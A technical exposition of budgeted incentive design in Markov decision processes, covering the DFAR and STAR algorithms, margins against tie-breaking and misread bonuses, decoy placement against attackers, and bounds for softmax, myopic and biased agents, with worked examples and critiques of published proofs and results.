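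U(s,c) = max_a [ g(s,a) + U(s′, c − ⌈ℓ(s,a)⌉) ]

where s′ is the next state, and it works even when states have several parents. In the four-path example, where s₄ has two parents, it gives 2, 3.5 and 5 at levels 0, 1 and 2, the same as DFAR.

Cycles are a separate difficulty because both algorithms work backwards, and a cycle has no last state to start from. Ben-Porat and colleagues remove cycles by time-layering, described earlier, which makes a separate copy of every state for each time step. Each transition leads to a copy at the next step, so the agent can never return to the same copy. The layered process has H times as many states, so DFAR takes H times as long. Layering does not make STAR usable on a random process with cycles, because a copy can still have several parents at the previous step.

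Layering can also lower the designer's payoff, because it rules out standing bonuses. In the earlier example of an agent that rests or works three times, suppose the designer gets 1 whenever the agent works, and B = 1. A standing bonus of 1 gives the designer 3, but in the layered process DFAR has enough budget to make the agent work at only one step, so the designer gets 1. This design is optimal for the layered process, but not for the original process if the designer can leave a bonus in place.

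### The simulation

Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random processes. Each has a start state followed by five layers of ten states. In every state before the last layer, the agent has ten actions, and each leads to a different state in the next layer. They drew the agent's and the designer's rewards for each action independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each process has only 100,000 paths, so they could find the true optimum by checking every path. The whole experiment took about 15 hours on a desktop computer.

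With no budget, the designer gets 2.5 on average. The agent chooses the path that is best for itself, and since the two sets of rewards are unrelated, the designer gets an average of 0.5 on each of the five steps. For comparison, a designer who could choose the path directly would average at least 4.5, because simply taking the best of ten rewards at each step gives 10/11 per step. The agent's own favourite path is worth at least as much to it, on average, but the designer's favourite path is worth only 2.5 to the agent. Inducing that path would therefore require an average budget of more than 2. (These estimates are not from the paper.)

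The first test fixes the budget at 1 and varies the grid step ε. DFAR's average payoff lies between the guarantee and the true optimum for every ε tested. The payoff does not change smoothly with ε, especially on coarse grids. Ben-Porat and colleagues attribute this to the position of the highest grid level. With a step of 0.4, for example, the highest level is 0.8, so DFAR cannot distinguish rewards between 0.8 and 1.

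The second test varies the budget B from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.1, with grid steps of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Payoffs rise toward the optimum as the grid gets finer. The results also become more accurate as B grows, because the extra Hε in the guarantee matters less.

On coarse grids, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With five steps and ε = 0.2, Hε is 1, so a designer who has to stay within a budget of 1 is guaranteed only the optimum for a budget of 0, minus 1. That averages 1.5, less than the 2.5 the designer would get without offering any bonuses. At ε = 0.01, the designer has to reserve only 0.05 of the budget and gets within 0.05 of the optimum for the rest.

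These tests are limited. Ben-Porat and colleagues used synthetic rewards because real ones depend on the application and are hard to obtain. Independent rewards are convenient, but in practice the two parties' rewards may be related. If the agent's rewards tend to be low where the designer's are high, bonuses have to be larger. All the test processes are deterministic, so the simulation provides no evidence about STAR.

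The processes are also too small to show DFAR's speed advantage over brute force. With ten layers instead of five, brute force would check 10 billion paths, 100,000 times as many. The bound on DFAR's running time would grow only about fourfold, because both the number of states and the horizon would double.

### Beyond trees and deterministic processes

For a posted budget, the reduction from maximum coverage implies that no algorithm like STAR or DFAR works for all processes with both random transitions and shared states, unless P = NP. The designer can still use mixed-integer programming for such processes.

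A cap on the expected payout is more promising. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives an FPTAS for finding a deterministic policy that maximises value while keeping a cost below a limit. The method works for any cost that can be calculated recursively over time and states. It covers limits on the expected cost, which had been an open question for deterministic policies, and limits that must hold with certainty, either on the final cost or at every step.

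The designer's problem under a payout cap has this form if bonuses attach to state-action pairs, a connection neither paper makes. The minimum expected payout needed to induce a policy is the agent's expected loss from following it, so the designer maximises V(π; g) while keeping that loss at or below B. In the small tree used to trace STAR, the best design offers bonuses totalling 1 but pays out only 0.2 + 0.3/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.6 on average, which equals the agent's expected loss under the induced policy.

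A payout cap removes STAR's double counting. If a state has two parents, the agent collects the bonus there whichever way it came, so the expected payout is the sum of the expected amounts collected by each route. But the plans can still conflict. McMahan extends each state with the value still required from it, so the chosen action can depend on how the agent got there. To induce such a policy, the designer may need bonuses that also depend on the agent's past, as in the payment schemes of Bollini and colleagues. This problem doesn't arise in trees, where each state has only one route to it, or in deterministic processes, where the agent follows only one path.

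Without a budget cap, the designer does not need to track budget levels. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) describes a backward calculation for a finite-horizon process in which the designer deducts payments from its own value. Starting from the last step, the designer finds the smallest payment that makes the agent choose each action, picks the action that leaves the designer the most value after payment, and carries both parties' values back to the previous step. One value per party and state is enough because money spent in one branch does not reduce what is available in another. The calculation assumes the designer knows the agent's transition probabilities.

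Hu and Tao (2026), in *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, also start from a designer who subsidises a perfectly rational agent. They show that the best subsidy leads to the policy that maximises the sum of the two parties' values, which agrees with the earlier argument for a designer without a cap.

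## Ties and misread bonuses: designing with a margin

The smallest bonuses that move an agent off its default policy leave it indifferent between the new policy and some alternative, so it may choose the alternative if it breaks the tie differently or slightly misreads a bonus. In the four-path example with a budget of 1, the agent stays on its default path if it breaks the tie the other way or reads the bonus on "left" in s₁ as 0.99, and the designer gets 2 instead of 3.5.

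### Optimistic and pessimistic value

Wu and colleagues measure the danger from ties by evaluating each design twice. The optimistic value of a bonus function is the designer's payoff when the agent picks the best response that suits the designer most. The pessimistic value is the payoff when the agent picks the one that suits the designer least:

- optimistic value of b = max V(π; g) over all best responses π to b
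- pessimistic value of b = min V(π; g) over all best responses π to b

Their main example is a 4×4 grid. The agent starts in cell (1,2) and has four steps. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The agent gets 3 for reaching cell (4,1) and 2 for reaching (4,3), and it cannot leave either cell once there. The designer can put a bonus x only on cell (3,3), which is on the way to (4,3), and gets a reward of 1 if the agent enters that cell. Because of obstacles, only two routes matter.

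| Route | Worth to the agent | Worth to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| through (3,3) to (4,3) | 2 + x | 1 |
| directly to (4,1) | 3 | 0 |

With a budget of 1, the designer can at most make the two routes equally good for the agent. The bonus x = 1 has an optimistic value of 1 and a pessimistic value of 0. Any smaller bonus gives the designer 0 in both cases, so no design within this budget guarantees the designer more than 0.

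The same gap opens in the four-path example whenever the budget is only just enough for a new path.

| Budget | Best optimistic value | Best pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2.2 | 5 | 5 |

Game theorists call the solution a strong Stackelberg equilibrium when ties are broken in the designer's favour and a weak one when they are broken against the designer. Wu and colleagues note that a weak equilibrium may not exist in general. With a fixed budget, the designer always has a best pessimistic design, because the agent has finitely many deterministic policies and so the designer's payoff can take only finitely many values. If the designer deducts payments from its own value, there may be no best pessimistic design, because there is no smallest bonus above the threshold.

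### Adding a small extra bonus

An obvious repair is to pay slightly more than the minimum. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions:

- The process has no cycles.
- The designer can add some amount ε to the posted total, however small.
- Among the policies that tie for the agent, one is strictly better for the designer than all the others.

The designer can then make that policy the agent's only best response. (Here we count policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches as one policy.)

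In each state s, the designer adds 2^h(s) · δ to the bonus on the wanted action, where h(s) is the largest number of actions the agent can still take from s. An agent that deviates in s gives up this extra bonus. The extra bonuses at least halve with every step, so those it can still collect add up to less than the one it gave up, and deviating always leaves it worse off.

In the four-path example, let δ = 0.01. The designer adds 0.04 to "left" in s₀, 0.02 to "left" in s₁ and 0.02 to one of the actions in s₂, a total of 0.08 extra. The path to s₃ is now worth 8.06 to the agent and the default path 8.04, so they no longer tie.

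The paper calls h(s) the depth of the state, but the proof works only if h(s) is measured upwards from the end of the process. Counting down from the start can break the tie the wrong way. For example, if the wanted action ends the process at once and the tied alternative leads to one more decision, the wanted action gets an extra δ and the later decision an extra 2δ, so the agent strictly prefers the alternative. The last line of the proof also contains a slip. It sets ε to 2^(H+1), but the extra bonuses add up to δ · Σ 2^h(s), so δ should be ε / Σ 2^h(s).

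The doubling weights make the agent's preference very weak in late states. In a chain of 20 decisions with an extra budget of 1, the last decision gets an extra bonus of about one millionth. This settles a tie for an agent that calculates exactly, but gives almost no protection against a misread bonus.

Zhang and Parkes point out that equal positive rewards on all the actions of a policy, with no rewards elsewhere, make that policy strictly optimal. The designer can therefore spread the budget better by adding the same small δ to every action of the target policy, a combination that neither paper makes. An agent that follows the target collects δ at every step, and no other policy can collect more. In the chain of 20 decisions, each decision gets an extra 0.05. The method works whenever all paths have the same number of steps, and in the discounted infinite-horizon model it works even with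 cycles.

Wu and colleagues give two cases in which a small extra bonus does not make the best response unique. One is the grid with a budget of 1, where the designer has nothing left to add. In the other, they remove an obstacle from the grid, which opens a second route through (3,3) to (4,3) and a second route to (4,1). For any x, the two routes through (3,3) are worth the same to the agent, and so are the two routes to (4,1), so the agent always has at least two best responses.

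Neither case contradicts the lemma. With a budget of 1, the designer can't add the ε that the lemma requires. With the obstacle removed, the designer can put a bonus on only one cell, while the lemma allows bonuses on individual actions along a route. The two routes through (3,3) also both give the designer a payoff of 1, so neither is strictly better and the tie between them is harmless.

Zhang and Parkes build a strict preference directly into their mixed-integer program. They add the constraint

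V(s) − Q(s,a) ≥ ε · (1 − x(s,a)) for every s and a

where x(s,a) = 1 marks the action the agent takes. For the marked action, the right-hand side is zero. Every other action has to be worth at least ε less to the agent. If we apply the constraint to the four-path example with ε = 0.1, the path to s₃ needs a posted total of 1.1 instead of 1, and the path to s₅ needs 2.1 instead of 2.

A larger ε gives more protection but rules out some designs that the budget would otherwise allow. If no bonus function satisfies the constraint for a given policy, a smaller ε may still work. The constraint also forbids harmless ties, so in the grid with two routes through (3,3), no bonus function can satisfy it, even with an unlimited budget.

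### Regions and margins

Wu and colleagues avoid both problems by asking how far the bonuses are from the point where the intended policy stops being a best response. They define a policy's allocation region as the set of all bonus functions to which it is a best response. (More precisely, they define a region for each occupancy measure, which records how often a policy uses each state-action pair, so policies with the same occupancy measure share a region.) In the grid with two routes, the region of the route through (3,3) is x ≥ 1 and the region of the route to (4,1) is x ≤ 1. The bonus x = 1 is on the boundary of both regions, so the agent is indifferent there.

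A bonus function is an interior point of a region if it stays inside the region after any sufficiently small change to the bonuses. Its margin is the largest number c such that the policy remains a best response after any change whose absolute amounts add up to at most c. If the policy also gives the designer the highest payoff possible within the budget, the bonus function is an optimal interior-point allocation.

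With a budget of 1.2, the designer can place a bonus of x = 1.2 on cell (3,3). The route through that cell is worth 3.2 to the agent, and the alternative is worth 3. This leaves a margin of 0.2, since the route stays optimal until the bonus falls below 1. An agent that reads the bonus as 1.05 values the route at 3.05 and still takes it, but an agent that reads it as 0.95 goes to (4,1) instead. The designer's payoff is 1, the same as the optimistic value at a budget of 1, but it no longer depends on how the agent breaks ties.

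The guarantee against ties applies to a designer who receives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in a state that can carry a bonus, and 0 otherwise. This fits a network defender who wants an attacker to end up in a decoy. For this designer, Wu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic value of an optimal interior-point allocation equals the best optimistic value.

To see why, suppose that two policies tie as the agent's best response but one gives the designer less. Lowering every bonus by the same tiny amount reduces the agent's return from each policy by that amount times the expected number of visits to the bonus states, and this number is the designer's payoff. The return therefore falls more for the policy that is better for the designer, which stops being a best response. The original bonuses were therefore on the boundary of that policy's region, not in its interior.

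The margin therefore protects against misread bonuses. If the absolute values of the agent's errors add up to less than the margin, the perceived bonuses stay inside the region, and the designer gets the full payoff even if the agent breaks ties unfavourably. With a margin of 0.2 and four bonus states, the design is safe if the agent misreads every bonus by less than 0.05, or misreads one by less than 0.2 and reads the rest correctly. Wu and colleagues also derive bounds for an agent that does not optimise exactly, which the next section covers.

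Some optimal policies can't be given a margin. In another grid from the paper, the designer can also put a bonus x₂ on cell (3,1), which is on the way to (4,1). The designer gets 1 if the agent enters either bonus cell. The routes are worth 2 + x₁ and 3 + x₂ to the agent. The agent can go up to start the first route, down to start the second, or right, which puts it on one of the two at random. Going right is a best response only if x₁ = x₂ + 1, so the bonuses that make it one lie on a line, which has no interior.

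All three choices give the designer 1, so the basic mixed-integer program may return any of them, but some allow much more protection than others. With a budget of 1.2, the largest margin is 0 for going right, 0.2 for going up with bonuses (1.2, 0), and 2.2 for going down with bonuses (0, 1.2). Going down allows the most because it is already the agent's default and the bonus only reinforces it. (These margins are not from the paper.) Wu and colleagues prove that the designer needs to consider only deterministic policies, but there are usually too many to check individually.

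A design with zero margin can still be safe. On the line x₁ = x₂ + 1, the agent may take either route, and a small error may determine which, but both routes lead through a bonus cell. The margin measures how stable one particular policy is, so it can understate how stable the designer's payoff is.

### When a robust optimum exists

Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal interior-point allocation exists exactly when some optimal design leaves part of the budget unspent. The designer can check this by solving one more mixed-integer program, which minimises the total bonus posted while keeping the designer's payoff optimal. If the minimum is below B, a robust optimum exists. In the grid the minimum is 1, so a robust optimum exists for a budget of 1.2 but not for a budget of exactly 1.

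In one direction the proof is short. If an optimal design has a positive margin, the designer can lower one of its bonuses slightly and the agent will still follow the same policy. The cheaper design is still optimal, and it leaves part of the budget unspent. (A design with no bonuses leaves the whole budget unspent anyway.)

For the other direction, if an optimal design leaves some budget unspent, the designer can use a little of it to raise every bonus by the same amount. This raises the agent's return from each policy in proportion to the designer's return from it, so any tie breaks in the designer's favour. If the increase is small enough, policies that were worse for the agent remain worse. The remaining best responses all give the designer the optimum, but they may visit individual bonus states at different rates. If they do, slightly lowering the bonus in one such state favours the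 policies that visit it least and leaves one of them with a positive margin.

The proof also shows how to apply the old advice to perturb a design slightly. Wu and colleagues trace this advice to a 2004 report by von Stengel and Zamir on games in which one player commits first. They object that nobody had explained how to find the right perturbation, and a careless change can settle the tie against the designer.

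If every optimal design uses the whole budget, no other method can protect the optimum against ties either. Suppose one of these designs gave the designer the optimum however the agent broke ties. If the designer lowered one of its positive bonuses by a small enough amount, the agent's best responses would all be policies that had already tied. Each of them gives the designer the optimum, so the reduced design would also be optimal. This contradicts the assumption that every optimal design uses the whole budget.

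### Maximising the margin

The designer first solves the basic mixed-integer program to find the best payoff, v*. A second program then looks for the bonuses b and occupancy measure m with the largest margin c among all designs that achieve v*:

- maximise c
- subject to b(s) ≥ 0 for every bonus state, and Σ b(s) ≤ B
- m is a valid occupancy measure with Σ m(s,a) · g(s,a) = v*
- m is a best response to b after any single bonus rises by c
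- m is a best response to b after any single bonus falls by c

The definition of the margin covers infinitely many combinations of errors, but the program needs to check only errors of size c in one bonus at a time. Any combination of errors that add up to at most c is a weighted average of these single-bonus errors. Allocation regions are convex, meaning they contain every weighted average of their points, so if all the single-bonus errors stay inside the region, the combinations do too.

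With K bonus states, this gives 2K best-response conditions, each with its own copy of the agent's values and losses. The occupancy measure is the same in all of them, so one binary variable per state-action pair is enough for all the copies. For a process with 36 states, four actions and two bonus states, the number of conditions linking occupancies and losses rises from 144 to 576, but the program still needs only 144 binary variables.

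In the 4×4 grid, the binding condition is that the route through (3,3) remains optimal after the bonus x falls by c. This requires 2 + x − c ≥ 3, or c ≤ x − 1. The budget limits x to 1.2, so the program sets x = 1.2 and returns c = 0.2. The basic program could return any bonus from 1 to 1.2, because all of these have the same optimistic value.

### When the designer has other goals

The guarantee against ties can fail if the designer cares about states that cannot carry a bonus. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the designer gets 1 if the agent enters cell (3,3) but can put a bonus only on cell (4,2), and the agent has no other source of reward. One route to (4,2) goes through (3,3) and another avoids it. The agent is willing to take either route for any positive bonus, so a bonus of 0.5 is an interior point of both routes' regions. The optimistic value is 1 but the pessimistic value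 is 0.

The earlier argument fails because lowering the bonus reduces the value of both routes equally. Wu and colleagues therefore introduce a stronger condition that allows changes to the agent's reward for any state-action pair, including pairs that cannot carry a bonus. The reward margin is the largest total change under which the intended policy remains a best response.

A positive reward margin ensures that no policy with a different occupancy measure ties with the intended policy. A tied policy would use some state-action pair more or less often than the intended policy does, so a small change in the reward for that pair would make the tied policy strictly better. In the example, a tiny extra reward for a step on the route that avoids (3,3) would make the agent take that route, so the reward margin is zero. A positive margin also protects against small errors in the designer's beliefs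 about the agent's own rewards.

The stronger condition excludes some safe designs. In the grid with two routes through (3,3), the agent never has a unique best response, so the reward margin is always zero even though the tie is harmless. Wu and colleagues do not determine exactly when an optimal design with a positive reward margin exists.

If the designer can put a bonus on every state-action pair, a robust optimum in the discounted model again exists exactly when some optimal design leaves budget unspent, though this result does not appear in their paper. The designer can spread part of the unspent amount equally over all the actions of the intended policy, which makes that policy strictly better for the agent than any policy with a different occupancy measure. Since there are only finitely many deterministic policies, the smallest lead over any such policy is positive, and so is the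 reward margin. The converse holds as before, because a designer with a positive margin can lower a bonus without changing the agent's behaviour.

### Tests on decoy placement

Wu and colleagues compared the basic program with the margin program on three decoy problems, each with a budget of 4. Two are grids, one with 36 cells, two real targets and two decoys, and the other with 100 cells and three of each. In both grids, the attacker moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. The third problem is an attack graph with one real target and two decoys. Moves there are also uncertain; for example, one action at the first node leads to its most likely successor with probability 0.7 and to each of three other nodes with probability 0.1. A real target is worth 1 to the attacker.

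To test for ties, they took all responses whose value to the attacker is within ε of the best and looked for the one that is worst for the defender. They prove that, as ε shrinks towards zero, the defender's payoff from this response approaches the optimum if and only if the design is safe against ties. They started at ε = 0.001 and lowered it in steps. The table gives the results for the largest and smallest ε they list.

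| Problem and program | Bonuses on the decoys | Margin | Predicted payoff | Worst payoff, largest ε | Worst payoff, smallest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36-cell grid, basic | 1.946, 1.774 | – | 0.433 | 0.107 | 0.398 |
| 36-cell grid, margin | 2.122, 1.869 | 0.087 | 0.433 | 0.379 | 0.433 |
| 100-cell grid, basic | 1.429, 0, 1.466 | – | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.494 |
| 100-cell grid, margin | 1.836, 0, 2.164 | 0.061 | 0.495 | 0.494 | 0.495 |
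| attack graph, basic | 1.218, 0 | – | 0.655 | 0.247 | 0.248 |
| attack graph, margin | 2.667, 1.333 | 1.333 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.655 |

On the attack graph and the 36-cell grid, the margin design avoids the losses that ties cause in the basic design, without lowering the predicted payoff. On the 36-cell grid, the two designs differ more at ε = 0.001, where the basic design may give the defender only a quarter of the predicted payoff and the margin design still gives 88%. On the 100-cell grid, Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the basic design is also an interior point, because the differences are close to the solver's numerical precision.

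The margin designs use more of the budget. The total rises from 1.218 to 4 on the attack graph and from 3.720 to 3.991 on the 36-cell grid. A defender with a fixed budget and no other use for it loses nothing, but one who could save the unused part would have to weigh the margin against the increase.

Wu and colleagues did not simulate an attacker who misperceives the decoys, so the margins are the only evidence on misread bonuses. A simulation within the margin would add little, because the theorem already guarantees the result. The guarantee is useful in practice only if real errors are smaller than the margins. If the attacker overvalues or undervalues both decoys on the 36-cell grid by the same percentage, the guarantee covers errors of up to about 2%. On the attack graph, it covers errors of up to 33%. An attacker who has to guess what a decoy is worth could easily be wrong by more than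 2%, so the guarantee is of limited use on the 36-cell grid.

Spare budget also doesn't turn into margin at a fixed rate. The basic design for the 36-cell grid leaves 0.28 of the budget unspent, yet the largest possible margin is only 0.087. With several decoys, a larger bonus on one can draw the attacker away from another and change the attacker's route.

Wu and colleagues searched for the largest margin by bisection, starting with a range from 0 to the full budget of 4 and halving it with each test. Ten tests determine the largest margin to within 0.004. A run of 20 tests would take almost two hours if each took as long as the slowest one mentioned earlier. They conclude that the robust design does not require significantly more computation, but they give no running times for the basic program for comparison.

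Three problems are also too few to show how often the basic program returns a fragile design. The paper lists cell (6,9) of the larger grid as both a real target and a decoy, so anyone who repeats the tests should check the layouts first.

### When the optimum needs the whole budget

If no robust optimum exists, the simplest solution is to increase the budget slightly. Any increase that leaves the best payoff unchanged allows a positive margin. In the 4×4 grid, each unit of budget above 1 adds a unit of margin.

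A designer who cannot get more money can aim for a lower payoff. If the designer sets aside a reserve t and finds the best payoff for a budget of B − t, that payoff can be achieved with a positive margin under the full budget, because the reserve serves as the unspent money in the existence proof. This holds for the decoy model and for bonuses on all state-action pairs.

In the three-gadget instance with a budget of 1, the optimal design puts 0.5 on each of gadgets 2 and 3. Its optimistic value is 0.40, but the agent is indifferent in both gadgets, so the design's pessimistic value is 0. Putting the whole budget on gadget 1, which requires only 0.6, gives a payoff of about 0.27 with a margin of 0.4. If the agent breaks each tie in the designer's favour with probability p, the optimal design's expected payoff is 0.40p. The safer design is better on average whenever p is below two thirds, even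 if the agent never misreads a bonus.

The margin program can find such compromises if the designer replaces v* with a lower target payoff. Wu and colleagues state their guarantees for optimal policies, but the argument against ties does not depend on optimality, so it works for any target. Solving the program for several targets gives the largest margin at each payoff, and the designer can then decide how much payoff to give up for a larger margin.

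Requiring a positive margin does not lower the best pessimistic value. Given any design, the designer can move the bonuses to a nearby interior point within the budget. Any policy that is a best response after the move was also one before it, so the designer's payoff is at least the old pessimistic value.

For deterministic processes, DFAR produces designs that leave the agent indifferent. A reserve of t fixes this too. The designer runs DFAR with a budget of B − t and then adds t/H to the bonus on each of the H steps of the chosen path. Any other path misses at least one of these additions, so the agent prefers the chosen path by at least t/H. With five steps and a reserve of 0.1, for example, this margin is at least 0.02.

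## Agents that optimise imperfectly

A margin protects the designer when the agent misreads the bonuses but still finds an exactly optimal policy for the rewards it perceives. Many agents do not plan that well. A person may sometimes pick the worse of two options, look only a few steps ahead or put off an unpleasant task. The designer can model the imperfection and choose the best bonuses for that model, or look for bonuses that work whenever the agent's response is close enough to optimal.

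### Softmax responses

A common model is the softmax response, also known as quantal response. If action a is worth Q(a) to the agent, bonus included, the agent takes it with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_{a′} exp(Q(a′)/τ)

The number τ > 0 is the temperature. When it is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is very high, the agent chooses almost at random.

Suppose the agent has two equally good actions, so it takes each half the time. If τ = 1, a bonus of 1 on one action multiplies that action's weight by e ≈ 2.72, and the agent takes it 73% of the time. If τ = 0.1, the same bonus raises the share to 99.995%. An agent that optimised perfectly would always take the action with the bonus, for any positive amount.

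Wu and colleagues describe an agent that makes a sequence of decisions and maximises its usual value plus τ times the discounted sum of the entropies of its choices. Entropy measures how random a choice is, from 0 if the agent is certain to take one action to log|A| if it picks among |A| actions with equal probability. This objective has a unique maximiser, so the designer needs no assumption about how the agent breaks ties.

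Designs that leave the agent indifferent do badly against a softmax agent, even at a very low temperature. In the three-gadget instance with a budget of 1, bonuses of 0.5 on gadgets 2 and 3 give the designer 0.40 if the agent breaks every tie in the designer's favour. A softmax agent goes left in each of these gadgets only half the time, so the designer gets about 0.20. The safer design puts the whole budget on gadget 1 and gives about 0.26 at τ = 0.1, because the agent goes left there 98% of the time.

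### Gradient methods for a smooth response

With a perfect optimiser, the designer's payoff is flat between jumps, so its slope gives no guidance. A softmax agent responds to every change in a bonus. In the example with two equally good actions, raising the bonus from 1 to 1.1 raises the share from 73% to 75%. The designer can therefore improve the bonuses in small steps. The procedure below follows from the softmax formula:

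1. Compute the agent's softmax policy for the current bonuses.
2. For each bonus, find how a small increase changes the probability of every action. The proportional change per unit of bonus is (n_a − n̄)/τ. Here n_a is the expected discounted number of times the agent collects the bonus after taking action a, and n̄ is the average of n_a over the agent's choices in that state.
3. Multiply each change in probability by what the action is worth to the designer, and add these up over the states the agent visits. The result is the slope of the designer's payoff.
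4. Move the bonuses a little way uphill, bring them back within the budget and repeat.

This is a bilevel method, because each step solves the agent's problem inside the designer's. Wu and colleagues list two other bilevel formulations. In *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process* (2022), by Chen, Yang and colleagues, the designer can change parts of the process other than the rewards, such as the transition probabilities. *PARL* (2024), by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, presents a framework for aligning the policies of reinforcement-learning agents.

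Smoothness helps only if the temperature is high enough. In state s₁ of the four-path example, the agent needs a bonus of 1 to be willing to go left. With a bonus of 0.5, it goes left 27% of the time at τ = 0.5 and 0.7% of the time at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the probability is about 2 in 10²², so the designer's payoff is again too flat for its slope to be useful.

A gradient method can also stop at a poor design. In the three-gadget instance at τ = 0.1, suppose it starts from bonuses of 0.5 on gadgets 2 and 3. Moving a little of the budget from gadget 2 to gadget 3 changes nothing, because the loss in one equals the gain in the other. Moving a little to gadget 1 lowers the payoff, because a small bonus there has almost no effect. The method therefore stays at a payoff of 0.20, although putting the whole budget on gadget 1 gives 0.26. Starting from several designs makes this less likely but does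 not rule it out.

### Short-sighted and time-inconsistent agents

Softmax agents make random mistakes, but people also make systematic ones. A myopic agent, for example, considers only the immediate reward. In the four-path example, it compares 5 for going left with 4 for going right in state s₀, and 3 with 2 in s₂. To get it to go right twice, the designer has to post a bonus of 1 on "right" in each state.

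These are the local bonuses from the formula given earlier, so this design works for both a myopic agent and one that plans ahead. Putting both units on "right" in s₂ works only for an agent that plans, because a myopic agent does not take later bonuses into account and never reaches s₂. The shared bonus on "finish", which let the designer use one bonus instead of two, fails with a myopic agent for the same reason.

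Savas and colleagues extend their work on myopic agents to an agent that plans N steps, carries them out and then plans the next N. They prove that steering this agent is computationally no easier than steering a myopic one. Their argument uses an expanded process, which they can build in time polynomial in N and the size of the original process.

Time-inconsistent agents can reverse their preference between two rewards as the rewards get closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, an agent may divide the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t. Suppose it can have 10 on a certain day or 15 the day after. Five days before, the options are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 and 15/7 ≈ 2.1, so it plans to wait. When the day comes, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so it takes the 10. With ordinary exponential discounting by a factor γ per day, the agent always compares 10 with 15γ, so its preference never reverses.

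An immediate bonus for waiting has to be 2.5, while a bonus added to the later reward has to be 5, because the agent values it at half.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of agent that discount hyperbolically in a gridworld. A naive agent heads for a large reward along a path that passes a small one, fails to foresee that the small one will tempt it, and stops there. A sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous path around the small reward. The two agents may need bonuses in different places. To keep the sophisticated agent off the dangerous path, for instance, a designer has to make it confident that it would resist the small reward. The paper also describes overconfident agents, which underestimate the risk of slipping into a region of negative reward. An incentive calculated from the true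 transition probabilities may be too small or too large for them.

Yu and Ho brought biased agents into environment design in *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (2022), but designing for a bias requires knowing its strength. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (2020) studies agents that overweight the cost of their next step, and notes that a designer who does not know how strong the bias is may be unsure how to set the reward. It therefore also considers biases drawn at random from a known distribution, and looks for the cheapest way to get two competing agents to behave optimally with high probability.

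An example with one agent and one step shows the trade-off. Suppose the step carries a penalty of 2, which the agent multiplies by its bias. A reward of 3 is enough for any bias up to 1.5, but an agent with a bias of 1.6 refuses. Motivating an agent with any bias up to 2 requires a reward of 4, more than an agent with a smaller bias needs.

### Guarding against every near-optimal response

The designer can avoid choosing a model by protecting against every δ-optimal response, meaning any response whose value to the agent is within δ of the best available. In *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023), Gan, Han and colleagues look for the leader's strategy with the highest payoff against the δ-optimal response that is worst for the leader. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper discusses when such a strategy exists and how to compute it in theory.

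In the four-path example, this protection adds δ to the required budget. If the agent may take any path within 0.5 of the best, the designer must raise the path to s₃ more than 0.5 above the default, which requires a posted total of more than 1.5 instead of 1. The path to s₅ requires more than 2.5 instead of 2. With a budget of 2, the designer can therefore guarantee only 3.5, compared with 5 from a perfect optimiser that breaks ties in the designer's favour.

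The designer's payoff also depends on whether the agent can randomise. In the 4×4 grid with a bonus of 1.2, the route through the bonus cell earns the agent 0.2 more than the direct route. If δ = 0.1 and the agent must pick one route, it takes the one through the bonus cell, as intended. If it can randomise, it may take the direct route half the time, because this lowers its average reward by only 0.1. The designer's payoff then falls from 1 to 0.5.

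Wu and colleagues prove a general bound for an optimal design with a positive margin. The value gap D is the agent's loss from following the best deterministic policy that is not a best response. Against the worst δ-optimal response, the designer keeps at least a share 1 − δ/D of the optimum. In the grid, this bound is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 50%, which is exact.

The margin gives another bound, which is not in the paper. In the decoy model with K bonus states and a margin of c, the intended policy stays optimal when every bonus falls by c/K. As in the earlier argument about ties, this cut lowers the agent's value for each policy by c/K times the designer's payoff from that policy. So if a policy gives the designer x less than the intended policy does, its value to the agent before the cut must be at least xc/K lower. An agent that accepts a value at most δ below its optimum can therefore reduce the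 designer's payoff by at most Kδ/c.

The published results for the 36-cell grid are inconsistent with this bound. With K = 2, a margin of 0.087 and δ = 0.001, the payoff can fall by at most 0.023, from 0.433 to 0.410. Wu and colleagues report a worst payoff of 0.379, so the margin and the worst payoffs cannot both be right. If the payoffs are right, those reported for δ = 0.0001 imply a margin of at most about 0.03, and the design would tolerate a common misreading of less than 1% instead of 2%. The results for the other two test problems are consistent with the bound.

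### How much a softmax agent can cost the designer

A softmax agent does not give up much value when its temperature is low, so a guard against near-optimal responses also works against it. Wu and colleagues prove that an optimal design with a positive margin gives the designer at least

(1 − 2τ · log|A| / (D(1 − γ))) · v*

where v* is the payoff from a perfect optimiser. The designer does not have to know τ when choosing the bonuses. The proof has three steps:

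1. The entropy of one choice is at most log|A|, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). This limits how much reward the agent will give up in order to act randomly.
2. The agent's behaviour is equivalent to a weighted average of deterministic policies. Every policy in the average that is not a best response lowers the agent's value by at least D, so these policies can have only a limited total weight.
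3. All the best responses give the designer v*, because the design has a positive margin. The other policies give the designer at least zero, because its rewards are not negative.

With a discount factor of 0.9, two actions and a value gap of 0.5, the subtracted term at a temperature of 0.01 is 2 × 0.01 × 0.693 / (0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28, so the designer keeps at least 72% of the optimum. At a temperature of 0.05, the term is about 1.39. This is above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

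The factor of 2 is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues bound the difference between two entropies by the sum of their largest possible values. Since neither entropy can be negative, the difference is at most one of those values. A softmax agent is therefore δ-optimal with δ = τ · log|A|/(1 − γ), and the earlier bound of 1 − δ/D applies.

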